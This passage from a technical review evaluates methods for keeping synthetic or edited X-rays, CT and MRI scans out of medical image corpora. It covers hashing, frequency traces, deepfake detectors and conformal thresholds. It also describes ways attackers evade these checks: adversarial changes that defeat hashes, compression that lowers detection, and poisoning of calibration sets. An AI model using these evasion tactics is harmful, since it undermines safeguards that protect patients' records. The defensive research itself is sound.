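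Of 1,000 matches checked by hand, 989 were real duplicates. Of 4,000 checked pairs that the program had not matched, each a scan and its closest candidate, 974 were also duplicates. Many of the missed duplicates were different reconstructions of the same scan, or images taken at different stages as contrast agent moved through the body. The standard hash search found 56,051 of the 118,487 identified duplicate pairs, or 47%. Adjusting the method to particular datasets and tracing overlaps manually revealed the rest. The true detection rate is probably lower, because some duplicates likely escaped all of these methods.

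Perceptual hashing can miss many copies that have been flipped or rotated. Duong and colleagues searched 7,200 brain images that the dataset's curator had described as free of duplicates. Using pHash to find candidates and pixel correlation to confirm them, they found 6,547 pairs. When they repeated the search with each image in all eight combinations of quarter turns and mirror reflections, they found another 18,076 pairs. In a sample of 130 accepted pairs, all showed either the same image or two slices from the same examination.

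With all orientations included, 79% of the test images had a copy among the training images. Vangala and colleagues had found 28.8% using pixel correlation alone, on test and training sets of the same size. Searching for mirrored copies is also important in a medical corpus because flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side. But comparing more orientations makes false matches between different patients' images more likely, so the second check becomes more important.

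Hashing is much worse at finding different images of the same patient. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* tested pHash with a threshold of 6 on slices from known patients. Of the pairs it matched, 81.6% came from the same patient, but it found only 5.8% of all same-patient pairs. A hospital therefore could not use pHash to check whether a new scan belongs to the patient named on it.

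### Learned fingerprints and deliberate evasion

A neural network can learn to recognise copies that pHash misses. One such network, SSCD, turns each image into an embedding of 512 numbers, and a program then compares embeddings by cosine similarity. *MONET* first removed about 21.6 million images with pHash, then used SSCD with a threshold of 0.75 to remove another 5.22 million, including cropped, recoloured and watermarked copies.

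SSCD can also produce false matches. It gave a similarity of 0.92 to two bar charts that used the same template but showed completely different data, while their pHashes were 20 bits apart. Chest X-rays also share a similar layout, so a hospital would need to test SSCD on its own images before relying on that threshold.

An attacker who knows about the hash can edit an image to evade it. Flipping or cropping is often enough against pHash. Learned hashes usually tolerate such edits better, but an attacker can compute small pixel changes that move the fingerprint past the threshold. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes a protection that does not require retraining the network. However, it made SSCD worse at recognising cropped and rotated copies, and its guarantee covers only pixel changes up to a set size.

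No published study appears to have tested perceptual hashing on a poisoned medical retrieval corpus. In the closest result, Liu and colleagues tested general-purpose systems and found that removing duplicates helped against only one of the two versions of their attack. In medicine, the usefulness of hashing would depend largely on where the attacker gets the images. M3Att starts from a real medical image, so a hash might find the original if the hospital has it, but the X-rays that MedThreatRAG generates would probably have no original.

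Hashing could also keep out images that someone has already rejected. Duong and colleagues found 76 test images that duplicated images the curator said he had replaced because of labelling problems. A hospital that keeps the hashes of images it removes can automatically catch them if they return, at least when nobody has cropped or flipped them.

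## Detecting the traces that image generators leave

A newly generated X-ray has no original for a hash to match, but its pixels may still contain traces of the generator. These traces are patterns that result from how the generator builds images and that a scanner would not normally produce. Some show up only in a mathematical transform of the image. Others, such as a blood vessel that ends abruptly, are visible to a trained eye.

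### Patterns left by enlarging

Most image generators make an image by enlarging a small array of numbers in steps, a process called upsampling. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) examines a generator that turns 100 numbers into an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

A simple way to double a row of pixels is to put a zero after each one and let the network's next layer fill the gaps. Take four equally bright pixels, (5, 5, 5, 5). The Fourier transform, which describes the row as a sum of waves, gives 20 at frequency zero and nothing elsewhere, because the brightness does not vary. With the zeros added, the row becomes (5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0). The transform still gives 20 at frequency zero, but it now gives another 20 at the highest frequency, where the brightness alternates from one pixel to the next. For any row of N pixels with transform X, the transform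 of the doubled row is:

X′(k) = X(k mod N), for k = 0, 1, …, 2N − 1

The new spectrum therefore contains two copies of the old one. The layer that fills the gaps weakens the extra copy but may not remove it. *Explicit Use of Fourier Spectrum in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) links what remains to the checkerboard patterns in some generated images. *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation* (2022) proves that, in two dimensions, the strongest value reappears at regular intervals across the spectrum.

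*Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) reduces an image's frequency spectrum to a single curve by combining all directions at each frequency. Real images had different curves from images made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator, and a classifier can use that difference to tell them apart. But a developer can train a generator to imitate the curve of real images, and *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a training penalty for this purpose.

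The pattern also depends on how the generator upsamples, or enlarges, the image. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) reports that inserting zeros tends to leave too much fine detail, while interpolating between neighbouring pixels tends to leave too little. It also concludes that upsampling alone cannot explain the differences between generated and real images. A detector therefore needs to check more than one frequency.

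In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) averaged the spectra of CT slices. The averages for real slices faded smoothly from the centre, while those for generated slices had streaks and uneven patches that varied with the generator. *Leveraging Multimodal CycleGAN for the Generation of Anatomically Accurate Synthetic CT Scans* (2024) provides weaker evidence. In selected examples, the spectra of its synthetic CT scans looked noisier than those of similar real scans, but a score computed from the spectra showed no significant difference.

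### Noise and anatomy

Every scanner adds noise, and its texture depends on the machine. Researchers describe this texture with the noise power spectrum. They take a patch I of Nₓ × Nᵧ pixels from a uniform area, subtract its average brightness Ī and apply the Fourier transform F:

NPS(fₓ, fᵧ) = |F{I − Ī}|² / (NₓNᵧ)

Measuring noise at each spatial frequency distinguishes fine grain, which is strongest at high frequencies, from blotchy noise, which is strongest at low ones, even if both patches vary in brightness by the same amount. *Unpaired Deep Learning Synthesis of Photon-Counting CT Material Basis Maps* (2026) uses this measure on patches of liver because noise texture is a key difference between two types of CT scanner. Noise also varies within a scan. In *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness of a Deep Neural Network* (2023), the noise level across 20 CT noise images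 closely followed the anatomy. A generator that spread the same grain evenly over lung and bone would therefore leave a trace, but an unfamiliar scanner can also produce noise that is new to a detector.

Anatomical errors are easier to explain to a doctor. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) worked with medical experts on a guideline for spotting edited scans. Besides noise and unnatural boundaries, it covers breaks in retinal vessels, asymmetry in the brain's folds, and lesions without their usual effects, such as a tumour with no swelling around it. But real patients can also have unusual anatomy, and a good generator may avoid all of these errors.

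### Reconstructing an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can serve as a detector because it tends to reproduce its own images more closely than real ones. In the method called DIRE (diffusion reconstruction error), a program first runs the model backwards to turn the image x₀ into the noise from which the model would have generated it. This step is the inversion, I. It then runs the model forwards from that noise, which is the reconstruction, R, and compares the result with the original. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) gives the error at each pixel as:

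DIRE(x₀) = |x₀ − R(I(x₀))|

In a made-up example, three pixels have brightnesses of 100, 120 and 90. A reconstruction of 101, 119 and 90 has an average error of 0.67, which suggests a generated image. A reconstruction of 104, 113 and 95 has an average error of 5.33, which suggests a real one. The usual explanation is that the model's own images are among those it can produce, whereas a real image contains details that the model loses when it converts the image to noise and back.

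AEROBLADE, a faster variant, adds no noise to the image and needs no training. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image. AEROBLADE compresses and decompresses the image with such a model's own encoder and decoder, then measures how much the result differs from the original.

Researchers disagree about how well reconstruction works when the image comes from a model other than the one used to reconstruct it, which matters because a hospital will rarely have the attacker's model. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes DIRE as effective even for unseen diffusion models, while *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) warns that the result depends on the model used for the reconstruction. The medical results support the warning. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues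 (2025) tested AEROBLADE on images from twelve medical generators. Its average accuracy was 62.7% on a collection in which half the images were real, and its accuracy for chest X-rays was 57.9%.

A poorly set threshold can also make a detector fail. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026), AEROBLADE scored exactly 50.0 for each of ten general-purpose generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to GPT Image-2. If these scores are accuracies on balanced sets, AEROBLADE probably put every image in the same class.

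### Two ways to build a detector

Most detectors learn from examples which traces to look for. In one design, developers train a whole neural network on real and generated images. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (Solaiyappan and Wen, 2021) compared five such networks and three simpler algorithms on CT scans with added or removed tumours and reported near-perfect accuracy. A network with millions of adjustable weights may, however, learn the quirks of the generator in its training set.

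The other design uses a large vision model that other developers have already trained for general purposes. The detector's developers leave its weights frozen, use it to turn each image into a list of numbers z, and fit only a simple classifier on top:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. According to *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization* (2026), detectors that use features from models such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, generalize better to unseen generators but still tend to overfit to their training images.

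Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, built a detector of this kind for chest X-rays. They used the vision model DINOv3 and fitted the classifier on 1,500 real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,500 images attributed to a diffusion model called Cheff. To set the threshold, they scored n = 3,000 other real X-rays and computed for each new image x:

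p(x) = (1 + number of those real X-rays that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

They flagged an image if p(x) was at most 0.05, meaning no more than 149 of the 3,000 real X-rays scored as high as that image or higher. This keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below 5% as long as new real images resemble the 3,000.

On new images from the same sources, the detector flagged 110 of 2,297 real X-rays (4.8%) and all 1,000 Cheff images. It also flagged 4,677 of 5,000 images (93.5%) from SynthCheX, a collection made with a generator not used in the detector's training. When Shahriyar and colleagues trained the detector on SynthCheX instead, it missed 114 of the 1,000 Cheff images.

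Part of this success may come from differences between the image collections that the generators didn't cause. A classifier that used only six simple pixel statistics caught 60.3% of the Cheff images and 55.6% of the SynthCheX ones, with false alarms on 2.2% of the real X-rays. Such statistics can differ between any two collections, for example because the files were processed differently. A fair test would process the real and generated images in the same way, though even then the real ones could differ because of the particular hospitals and scanners they came from.

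Shahriyar and colleagues also tested whether choosing the best-looking images helps an attacker. A vision-language model selected 20 submissions from 1,000 SynthCheX images, and each had to pass the detector and a separate image-quality check. Two of 20 randomly chosen images passed both, compared with one of 20 chosen for quality and two of 20 chosen for looking authentic. The test was too small to rule out a modest advantage, but there was no sign that more realistic images have weaker traces.

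### MedForensics: twelve generators and a bank of examples

MedForensics, the collection by Li, Xing and colleagues, contains 58,000 real and 58,000 generated images, covering ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides, MRI, CT and X-ray. Ten of the twelve generators are diffusion models. The researchers used 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing, so the main test has no images from generators that weren't in the training set.

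The detector DSKI adds small trainable modules called adapters to CLIP. One part of each adapter uses filters of several sizes to pick up visible flaws, and another suppresses the picture's content so that unusual relations between neighbouring pixels stand out.

When it tests an image, DSKI also compares it with a bank of 16 real and 16 generated images. Each bank image casts a vote for its own class, with a weight that depends on its cosine similarity to the new image:

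weight = e^−α(1 − cos), with α = 0.1

DSKI multiplies the total votes by 10 and adds them to the adapted model's own scores. For example, if the new image had a similarity of 0.8 to every generated image in the bank and 0.6 to every real one, the votes would total 15.68 for "generated" and 15.37 for "real". Multiplied by 10, the difference would add about 3.1 points in favour of "generated". To cover a new generator, a hospital can add a few of its images to the bank without retraining.

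Average accuracy was 91.6%, compared with 71.8% for UniFD, which uses CLIP features without medical additions. The adapters alone reached 86.0% and the bank alone 75.3%. For retinal images from a generator outside the collection, accuracy was 86.6%, and adding a few examples to the bank raised it by 2.1 points.

DSKI was least accurate on X-rays, at 83.4%. Li, Xing and colleagues do not report false alarms separately. If the error rate was the same for real and generated images, a hospital that added 500 genuine X-rays a day would get about 83 false alarms a day. All the generated X-rays came from Cheff, and the DINOv3 classifier caught every Cheff image in its own test. The two studies used different test images, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of vision model and the preparation of the images can matter more than an elaborate design.

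### CTForensics: one generator in training, ten in testing

Li, Tan and colleagues designed a harder test of generalisation, CTForensics, which contains 75,990 CT slices. The training set has 23,000 real slices and 23,000 from a single generator, HA-GAN. The other 29,990 slices form a balanced test set that includes images from HA-GAN and nine other generators.

Their detector, ESF-CTFD, examines each slice at three resolutions. It first applies a wavelet transform, which separates broad structures from fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. A second filter subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of its neighbours. If a pixel of 100 has neighbours of 101 and 99, the differences are 1 and −1, and they stay the same if the area is 50 units brighter. This makes small irregularities easier to find in both dark lung and bright bone. A later stage applies a Fourier transform to find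 patterns that extend across the whole slice. Removing that stage and the step that selects among its features lowered average accuracy from 96.01% to 81.98%.

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the generators. ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and FreqNet is an earlier frequency-based detector.

| Generated slices | ResNet-50 | UniFD | FreqNet | ESF-CTFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
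| HA-GAN, whole slice, also in training | 99.98 | 99.75 | 99.95 | 100.00 |
| MedSyn, whole slice | 100.00 | 99.15 | 53.55 | 80.75 |
| Text2CT, whole slice | 50.05 | 50.32 | 93.08 | 99.22 |
| CT-GAN, tumour added or removed | 50.00 | 50.00 | 98.46 | 89.83 |
| Stable Diffusion, tumour added or removed | 50.00 | 49.91 | 97.93 | 91.12 |

All the detectors were nearly perfect on the generator they were trained on, so their scores there give almost no information about how they will do on others. ESF-CTFD scored only 80.75% on MedSyn largely because its threshold didn't suit that generator. Its average precision there, which measures how well it ranks generated slices above real ones, was 99.91%, so a different threshold would have separated the two almost completely. A hospital could find that threshold only if it already had images from the new generator.

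All the real slices come from one collection, CT-RATE, while the generated ones come from many sources. This matters most for the edited slices, because a detector could distinguish them from real slices by recognising that the underlying scan is not from CT-RATE, without finding the tumour. A fairer comparison would use the same scans before and after editing.

### MedForge: lesions added and removed

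MedForge-90K makes that comparison possible because it contains both real and edited images. Chen and colleagues collected 30,000 real chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. They then used ten image editors, including GPT-Image and Stable Diffusion, to make 30,000 images with a lesion added to a healthy scan and 30,000 with a lesion removed from a diseased one. One language model wrote the editing instructions and another checked the results. Each instruction was revised until the edit looked plausible or the attempt was abandoned.

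Comparing the edited image with its original, pixel by pixel, shows where the edit is. Chen and colleagues used these locations to train MedForge-Reasoner, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that first draws a box around the suspicious area, then gives its reasons and finally classifies the image as real or fake. During training, it earned a reward based on how much of the true area T its predicted box P covered:

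coverage = |T ∩ P| / |T|

This reward does not penalise a box that is too large. If a true area of 20 × 20 pixels lies inside a predicted box of 40 × 40, coverage is 1, but the stricter intersection over union, |T ∩ P| / |T ∪ P|, is 400/1,600, or 0.25. The median intersection over union in the test was also about 0.25, so a reviewer would typically get a rough area to inspect.

| Test of MedForge-Reasoner | Accuracy (%) |
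|---|---|
| All editors and edit types in training | 99.23 |
| Four of the ten editors left out of training | 93.94 |
| Added lesions left out of training | 95.93 |

A version that only answered real or fake, with no box or reasons, reached 99.42%. The explanations may help a person check the decision, but they did not make it more accurate.

Chen and colleagues also tested the model on four other collections and reported accuracies from 90.7% to 99.6%. Two of these contained only fakes, so the researchers added real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which had also supplied the real X-rays for MedForge-90K. The results for those two therefore give little evidence about how often the model would raise false alarms at an unfamiliar hospital.

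A later result casts doubt on the 99.23% figure. In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026), who also worked on the original study, tested the model on 2,000 undistorted images from the held-out part of MedForge-90K and measured an accuracy of 76.5%. The model correctly classified 53.8% of the real images as real, compared with 99.24% in the original study. The new test used a different mix of real and edited images, but that cannot explain the drop in accuracy on real images alone. Until the discrepancy is resolved, a hospital should not rely on the higher figure.

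### Why whole images and local edits need different detectors

A generator that makes a whole X-ray can leave traces throughout the image, but a local edit may leave them only around the lesion. In MedForge-90K, the edited area averages between 4% and 6% of the image, depending on the type of scan. Suppose a detector scores each patch for traces, giving 0.9 to a generated patch and 0.1 to a real one, then averages the scores. A fully generated image would score 0.9, but a real image with 5% of its area edited would score 0.14, barely above the 0.1 of an untouched image.

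Shrinking the image makes this worse. ESF-CTFD first reduces each slice to 128 × 128 pixels. On a slice 35 cm wide, a 10 mm nodule is then less than 4 pixels across, so most of its fine texture is gone. The attacker may also blend the edited part into the rest of the scan, as a touch-up step does in *M3Dsynth* (2023), a collection of CT scans with lung nodules added or removed by three kinds of generator.

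The CTForensics results only partly fit this explanation. ResNet-50 and UniFD, trained on whole generated slices, did no better than guessing on the two sets with edited tumours. A different threshold would not have helped ResNet-50, whose average precision was about 34% on both sets, below the 50% expected from random ranking. But both detectors also failed on Text2CT, which generates whole slices, and FreqNet did very well on the edited sets. Local editing is therefore not the only cause of failure, and differences between the collections may have helped FreqNet.

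A detector built for local edits has the reverse problem. It can learn to compare a suspicious area with its surroundings, but in a fully generated image both come from the same generator, so there may be no boundary or change in noise. When Shahriyar and colleagues tested MedForge-Reasoner on 300 X-rays from each of their sources, it flagged 58% of the Cheff images and 59% of the real NIH images as fake, so it did not separate Cheff images from real ones. It flagged 83% of the SynthCheX images, only 24 percentage points more than the real ones. The real X-rays also came from a different source than those in its training, so the test does not show how much of the failure was due to whole-image synthesis.

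A hospital that expects both kinds of attack should check its detector's results on each kind separately, because an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

### A harmless synthetic image and a real image with a false report

Even a perfect trace detector would flag harmless images. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), models trained only on generated images learned to recognise pneumonia, kidney stones and retinal detachment in real ones. Models trained on cropped chest X-rays did better than those trained on the originals, which had wide margins and the generator's watermark. An honest user may therefore have good reason to crop out the watermark, the most obvious sign that an image is synthetic.

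Shahriyar and colleagues point out that the same synthetic image is harmless as declared training material but unsupported as the record of a patient's examination. A detector gives it the same score in both cases because the score depends only on the pixels. If a teaching corpus held 50 declared synthetic X-rays, a detector with the 93.5% detection rate measured on SynthCheX would correctly flag about 47 of them, but removing them would make the corpus worse.

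Conversely, a detector that checks only images can't tell whether a real X-ray has a false report. If an attacker picks real X-rays without regard to their detector scores and rewrites only the reports, the detection rate for these entries equals the ordinary false-alarm rate at every threshold, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. At the 4.8% false-alarm rate measured on the NIH X-rays, the detector would flag about 48 of 1,000 such entries.

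## False alarms when the hospital, file format or generator changes

Shahriyar and colleagues' DINOv3 classifier flagged 4.8% of genuine NIH X-rays, close to its 5% target, using a threshold set on other X-rays from the same collection. A hospital would run such a detector on images from other scanners and in other file formats, where the false-alarm rate can rise more than tenfold.

### Setting a threshold on genuine images

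A detector's score has no natural cut-off, so developers choose one by scoring a set of genuine images, called the calibration set. Shahriyar and colleagues did this using a conformal p-value for each new image. They counted the calibration images that scored at least as high as the new one, added 1, and divided the result by the size of the calibration set plus 1.

Suppose a hospital calibrates a detector on 19 genuine X-rays, and the two highest scores are 0.60 and 0.42. If a new image scores 0.50, one calibration image scores at least that high, so p = (1 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.10 and the detector does not flag the new image at the 5% level. An image that scores 0.70 scores higher than all 19, so p = (0 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.05 and the detector flags it.

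If the new image is genuine and comes from the same source as the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. This holds even for a useless detector, because it depends only on the ranking. A low p-value therefore indicates only that few genuine images score as high, which is different from the probability that the image is genuine.

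The guarantee holds only if new genuine images are exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Developers must also finalize the scoring rule before they use the calibration set.

Even then, 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that a hospital with an "unlucky" set can get a persistently wrong rate, and it proposes stricter p-values that hold for most individual sets. Larger sets keep the rate closer to 5%. By a standard calculation, the true false-alarm rate falls between about 4.2% and 5.8% for 95% of sets with 3,000 images, and between about 1.6% and 9.9% for 95% of sets with 100.

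The calibration images must also be genuine, and a hospital that takes them from a live archive may not know whether they are. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proves that, in realistic settings without an attacker, a few bad images in the set make the detector flag fewer images, so false alarms stay below the target but the detector misses more bad images. For example, if 300 of 3,000 calibration images came from a generator and scored higher than all the genuine ones, the threshold would fall in the middle of the generated images' scores, and the detector would miss about half of that generator's new images.

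The proof does not cover deliberate contamination. At the 5% level, an attacker who planted 150 images with extremely high scores among the 3,000 calibration images could push the threshold above the score of every image he wanted to submit later. The paper's remedy is to have people label the most suspicious calibration images and remove only those confirmed as bad.

### The same threshold at another hospital

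To test the effect of changing hospitals, Shahriyar and colleagues ran their classifiers on 957 genuine X-rays from Open-I, the Indiana University collection also known as IU-Xray. They kept the thresholds they had set on NIH images. The DINOv3 classifier flagged 568 of the X-rays (59.4%) as synthetic.

They also tried other ways of representing the image. One classifier used the vision encoder of MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model. Another averaged DINOv3's embeddings of the image's patches instead of using its single summary embedding. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier flagged at the nominal 5% level.

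| Classifier | NIH, genuine | Open-I, genuine | SynthCheX, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, summary embedding | 4.8 | 59.4 | 93.5 |
| DINOv3, average of patches | 5.4 | 30.5 | 88.1 |
| DINOv3, also trained on processed copies | 4.2 | 51.5 | 92.9 |
| Medical encoder | 4.7 | 15.9 | 93.5 |
| Six pixel statistics | 2.2 | 2.8 | 55.6 |

The medical encoder and the main DINOv3 classifier performed almost identically on NIH and SynthCheX images, but on Open-I the medical encoder flagged 152 images and DINOv3 flagged 568. A developer with only NIH images would have had no reason to prefer either one.

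A likely cause is that all the genuine training images came from NIH. The classifier was trained to separate NIH X-rays from Cheff images, so it could use any peculiarity of the NIH files to do so. An X-ray from Indiana lacks those peculiarities, so the classifier may mistake it for a generated image. Shahriyar and colleagues describe their classifiers as telling collections apart and caution against treating them as certified forensic tools.

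With a stricter threshold, set at the nominal 1% level, DINOv3 still flagged 39.1% of the Open-I images, and its detection rate on SynthCheX fell to 86.8%. To bring false alarms on Open-I down to 5%, a hospital would have to raise the threshold further and accept an even lower detection rate. The study did not recalibrate on Open-I, so the size of that further drop is unknown. The medical encoder had far fewer false alarms on Open-I at the 1% level (6.4%) and still detected 84.2% of synthetic images, so most of its problem at the new hospital is where the threshold is set.

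The mix of patients can also change the false-alarm rate. Among NIH X-rays, the medical encoder flagged 9.8% of those with a reported finding but only 2.4% of those without one. About 31% of the test images had a finding, so the overall rate was 4.7%. If 80% of the X-rays in a corpus had a finding, the same classifier would flag about 8.3%, and most of the images lost would be those with findings, which make the corpus useful. DINOv3's rates for the two groups were closer, at 5.5% and 4.5%.

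*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes the same weakness in classifiers that diagnose disease. When the researchers resampled their test set to change the mix of diagnoses, the guarantee failed. They suggest resampling or weighting the calibration set to match a hospital's usual mix, if the hospital knows it from past records.

### Compression: threshold drift and ranking loss

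Changing the file can raise false alarms in two ways. In threshold drift, the detector's scores shift, but generated images still score higher than genuine ones. For example, if genuine images score 0.1 and 0.2 and generated ones score 0.7 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.4 separates them. If compression then adds 0.5 to every score, that threshold flags all four images, but a threshold of 1.0 would separate them again. In ranking loss, the scores of the two groups overlap. If the genuine images score 0.6 and 0.9 after compression and the generated ones score 0.7 and 0.8, no threshold can separate them.

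Shahriyar and colleagues measured both effects on 1,000 images from each collection, in 12 processed versions and one unprocessed version. They first applied the NIH threshold unchanged, then recalibrated it on genuine NIH images processed the same way.

With the threshold unchanged, JPEG compression at quality 75 raised the number of genuine images flagged from 45 to 820 of 1,000. It also raised the number of SynthCheX images flagged from 954 to 987 of 1,000, so a test that counted only detections would have shown an improvement. Recalibrating the threshold reduced false alarms to 65 but also reduced detections to 486.

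The rise from 45 to 820 is mainly due to threshold drift. Scores for genuine images normally lie near zero, with the middle half spanning only 0.006. Compression raised the typical score by 0.2, while the threshold is about 0.04, judging by the example images in the study's supplement. The detections lost after recalibration reflect poorer ranking of images by score, since AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell from 0.987 to 0.841.

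The table shows how many images the classifier flagged, first out of 1,000 genuine NIH images and then out of 1,000 SynthCheX images. The last column gives the results when the developers also trained the classifier on processed images.

| Processing | Old threshold | Recalibrated | Retrained and recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 / 954 | 45 / 954 | 43 / 940 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 503 / 988 | 36 / 907 | 37 / 937 |
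| JPEG, quality 75 | 820 / 987 | 65 / 486 | 41 / 906 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 950 / 998 | 68 / 355 | 52 / 845 |
| Shrunk to 128 pixels and enlarged again | 807 / 978 | 117 / 595 | 48 / 886 |
| Shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 485 / 838 | 47 / 287 | 62 / 717 |
| Outer 26 pixels blacked out | 90 / 827 | 62 / 803 | 54 / 831 |

Even JPEG compression at quality 95, which a viewer would hardly notice, made the old threshold flag half of the genuine images. This was almost entirely drift, since the classifier still caught 907 of the 1,000 generated images after recalibration. Shrinking images to 64 pixels mostly caused ranking loss, because it removes the fine detail that contains many generator traces, and a new threshold cannot restore it.

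The 117 false alarms after recalibration at 128 pixels are too many to be explained by chance, since a 5% rate would give about 50. The calibration images came from the NIH collection's official training and validation lists, and the test images came from its test list. The two groups may differ in some way that matters only at this resolution. The study does not explain the excess, but the result suggests that exchangeability can fail within a single collection.

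Recalibrating by format also creates a weakness that attackers can exploit. If a hospital sets a separate threshold for heavily compressed images, an attacker can compress a generated X-ray to quality 50 before submitting it. This would cut the chance of detection from about 95% to 36%. Under the old threshold, compression would have made detection more likely, but that threshold is unusable because it rejects 95% of genuine images in this format.

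### Adding a quality check

Shahriyar and colleagues required each image to pass both the DINOv3 classifier and a second check, in which MedGemma judged whether the image was a usable chest X-ray. The conformal guarantee covers only the classifier's own false alarms, so it does not extend to this combined rule.

Requiring images to pass both checks rejected 662 of the 2,297 genuine X-rays (28.8%) and let through 152 of the 5,000 SynthCheX images. No Cheff image passed. The classifier alone rejected 110 genuine X-rays and let through 323 SynthCheX images, so adding the quality check stopped another 171 synthetic images but also rejected another 552 genuine ones. In a real archive, where synthetic images are probably much rarer than in this test, the quality check would reject even more genuine X-rays for each synthetic image it stopped.

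The quality check also rejected some kinds of X-ray more often than others. It passed 83.1% of X-rays taken in the standard position, with the beam entering from the back, but only 47.5% of those taken from the front, which is the usual view for portable X-rays at the bedside. It passed 83.4% of X-rays without a reported finding and 55.1% of those with one. Screening a corpus this way would gradually reduce the share of X-rays from the sickest patients.

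The check also may not measure quality well. In a separate test, the researchers compared images with blurred, shrunk or noisy copies. MedGemma rated the original above the copy in 650 of 1,800 pairs and the copy above the original in 426. The rest were ties or had no usable answer. MedGemma rejected all 60 inputs that were not X-rays, such as blank fields and random noise, so the check may still help catch broken files.

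### MedForge-RSI: adapting a detector after deployment

The original study of MedForge-Reasoner reported an accuracy of 99.2% on familiar data. Chen and Feng tested how the same detector would perform in deployment. On 100 authentic and 100 edited images, it caught 99% of the edited images but wrongly rejected 40% of the authentic ones. Its accuracy was 59.0% on 2,000 images distorted to imitate what happens to images in circulation, such as printing and rescanning, screen capture, and shrinking to 35% of the original size.

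The detector labeled most images fake. It recognized only 22.1% of the authentic distorted images as real, and its overall accuracy of 59.0% implies that it flagged about 96% of the edited ones. A detector with a very different design showed much the same pattern on compressed X-rays under the old NIH threshold.

The scans behind the 40% figure were undistorted and came from the same benchmark as the training data, so neither a new hospital nor a new file format explains why the detector rejected too many authentic scans. A new generator does not seem to be the main problem either. Accuracy was 77.0% on a set with unfamiliar edits and 79.5% on the ordinary set, a difference well within the margin of error for 200 images.

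Chen and Feng's method, MedForge-RSI, leaves the model's weights alone and changes the material it receives with each image. It runs for 20 rounds, and each round works as follows:

1. The detector classifies 40 new images, half of them fake, and then receives the correct labels.
2. It reviews its errors and proposes short notes, such as a warning that a certain diaphragm shape is normal. It can also write small programs that measure something in the image.
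3. The system tests each proposal on images from the current round and on 100 separate labelled images. It rejects a proposal that reduces the number of correct answers in the first test, or reduces it by more than one in the second.

The raw output of these programs was often worthless, and 26% of them printed fixed numbers unrelated to what they had computed. The system therefore compares each reading with earlier readings from known real and fake images, and reports "no signal" if the real and fake readings overlap. This is much like a conformal p-value, which compares a score with scores from genuine items.

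The best-supported version combines three separate reviews of the errors in each round. On the final test of 2,000 clean and 2,000 distorted images, it gave these results, in percent:

| | Clean, before | Clean, after | Distorted, before | Distorted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.5 | 87.9 | 59.0 | 70.5 |
| Authentic images passed | 53.8 | 89.3 | 22.1 | 58.8 |
| Edited images caught | 99.2 | 86.4 | 95.9 | 82.2 |

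The "before" figures for edited images can be calculated from the other two because each test set was half authentic. The method greatly reduced false alarms, but the detector now missed about 14% of clean edits instead of 1%, and it still labelled 41% of authentic distorted images as fake. Part of the gain could come simply from making the detector less likely to label any image as fake. MedForge-Reasoner gives a verdict without a score, so AUROC can't be used to measure how much its ability to separate authentic from edited images improved.

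The results also varied with the images the detector learned from. One version reached 87.0% on the main test set, but 76.5% and 74.5% when Chen and Feng had it learn from new images. Its average over the three runs, 79.3%, was no better than the unadapted detector's. The version with three reviews reached 86.5% in its first run and 81.5% in its second, and the share of edits it caught fell from 93% to 70%. A hospital that ran the method once could therefore end up with a detector that misses far more edits than it expected.

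A full run uses 800 labelled images for learning and 200 more for testing proposals. Half of the images are fakes. A hospital can get genuine images from its own scanners, but it would have to make or obtain the fakes, and these would come only from generators it already knew about. Chen and Feng drew their learning images from the same benchmark as the final test, which probably made them more useful than a hospital's own would be.

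The labelled test images are essential. During one batch of runs, a programming error disabled the test and let every proposal through. One version finished at 69.5% in that batch and later reached 87.0% with the test working. Chen and Feng attribute the whole 17.5-point gap to the missing test, but that version averaged 79.3% over three runs, so the true effect may be closer to 10 points.

### What each remedy recovers

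**Local recalibration** is the easiest remedy and should come first, because it needs only genuine images and directly corrects threshold drift. File formats are easy to cover, because a hospital can compress or resize the same 3,000 images in different ways and calculate a threshold for each version, as Shahriyar and colleagues did. A new hospital or scanner is harder to cover, because it needs its own trusted images. Recalibration also hides ranking loss. A hospital that checked only its false-alarm rate after JPEG compression at quality 75 would see a rate of 6.5% and might not realise that the detector had started to miss half of the generated images.

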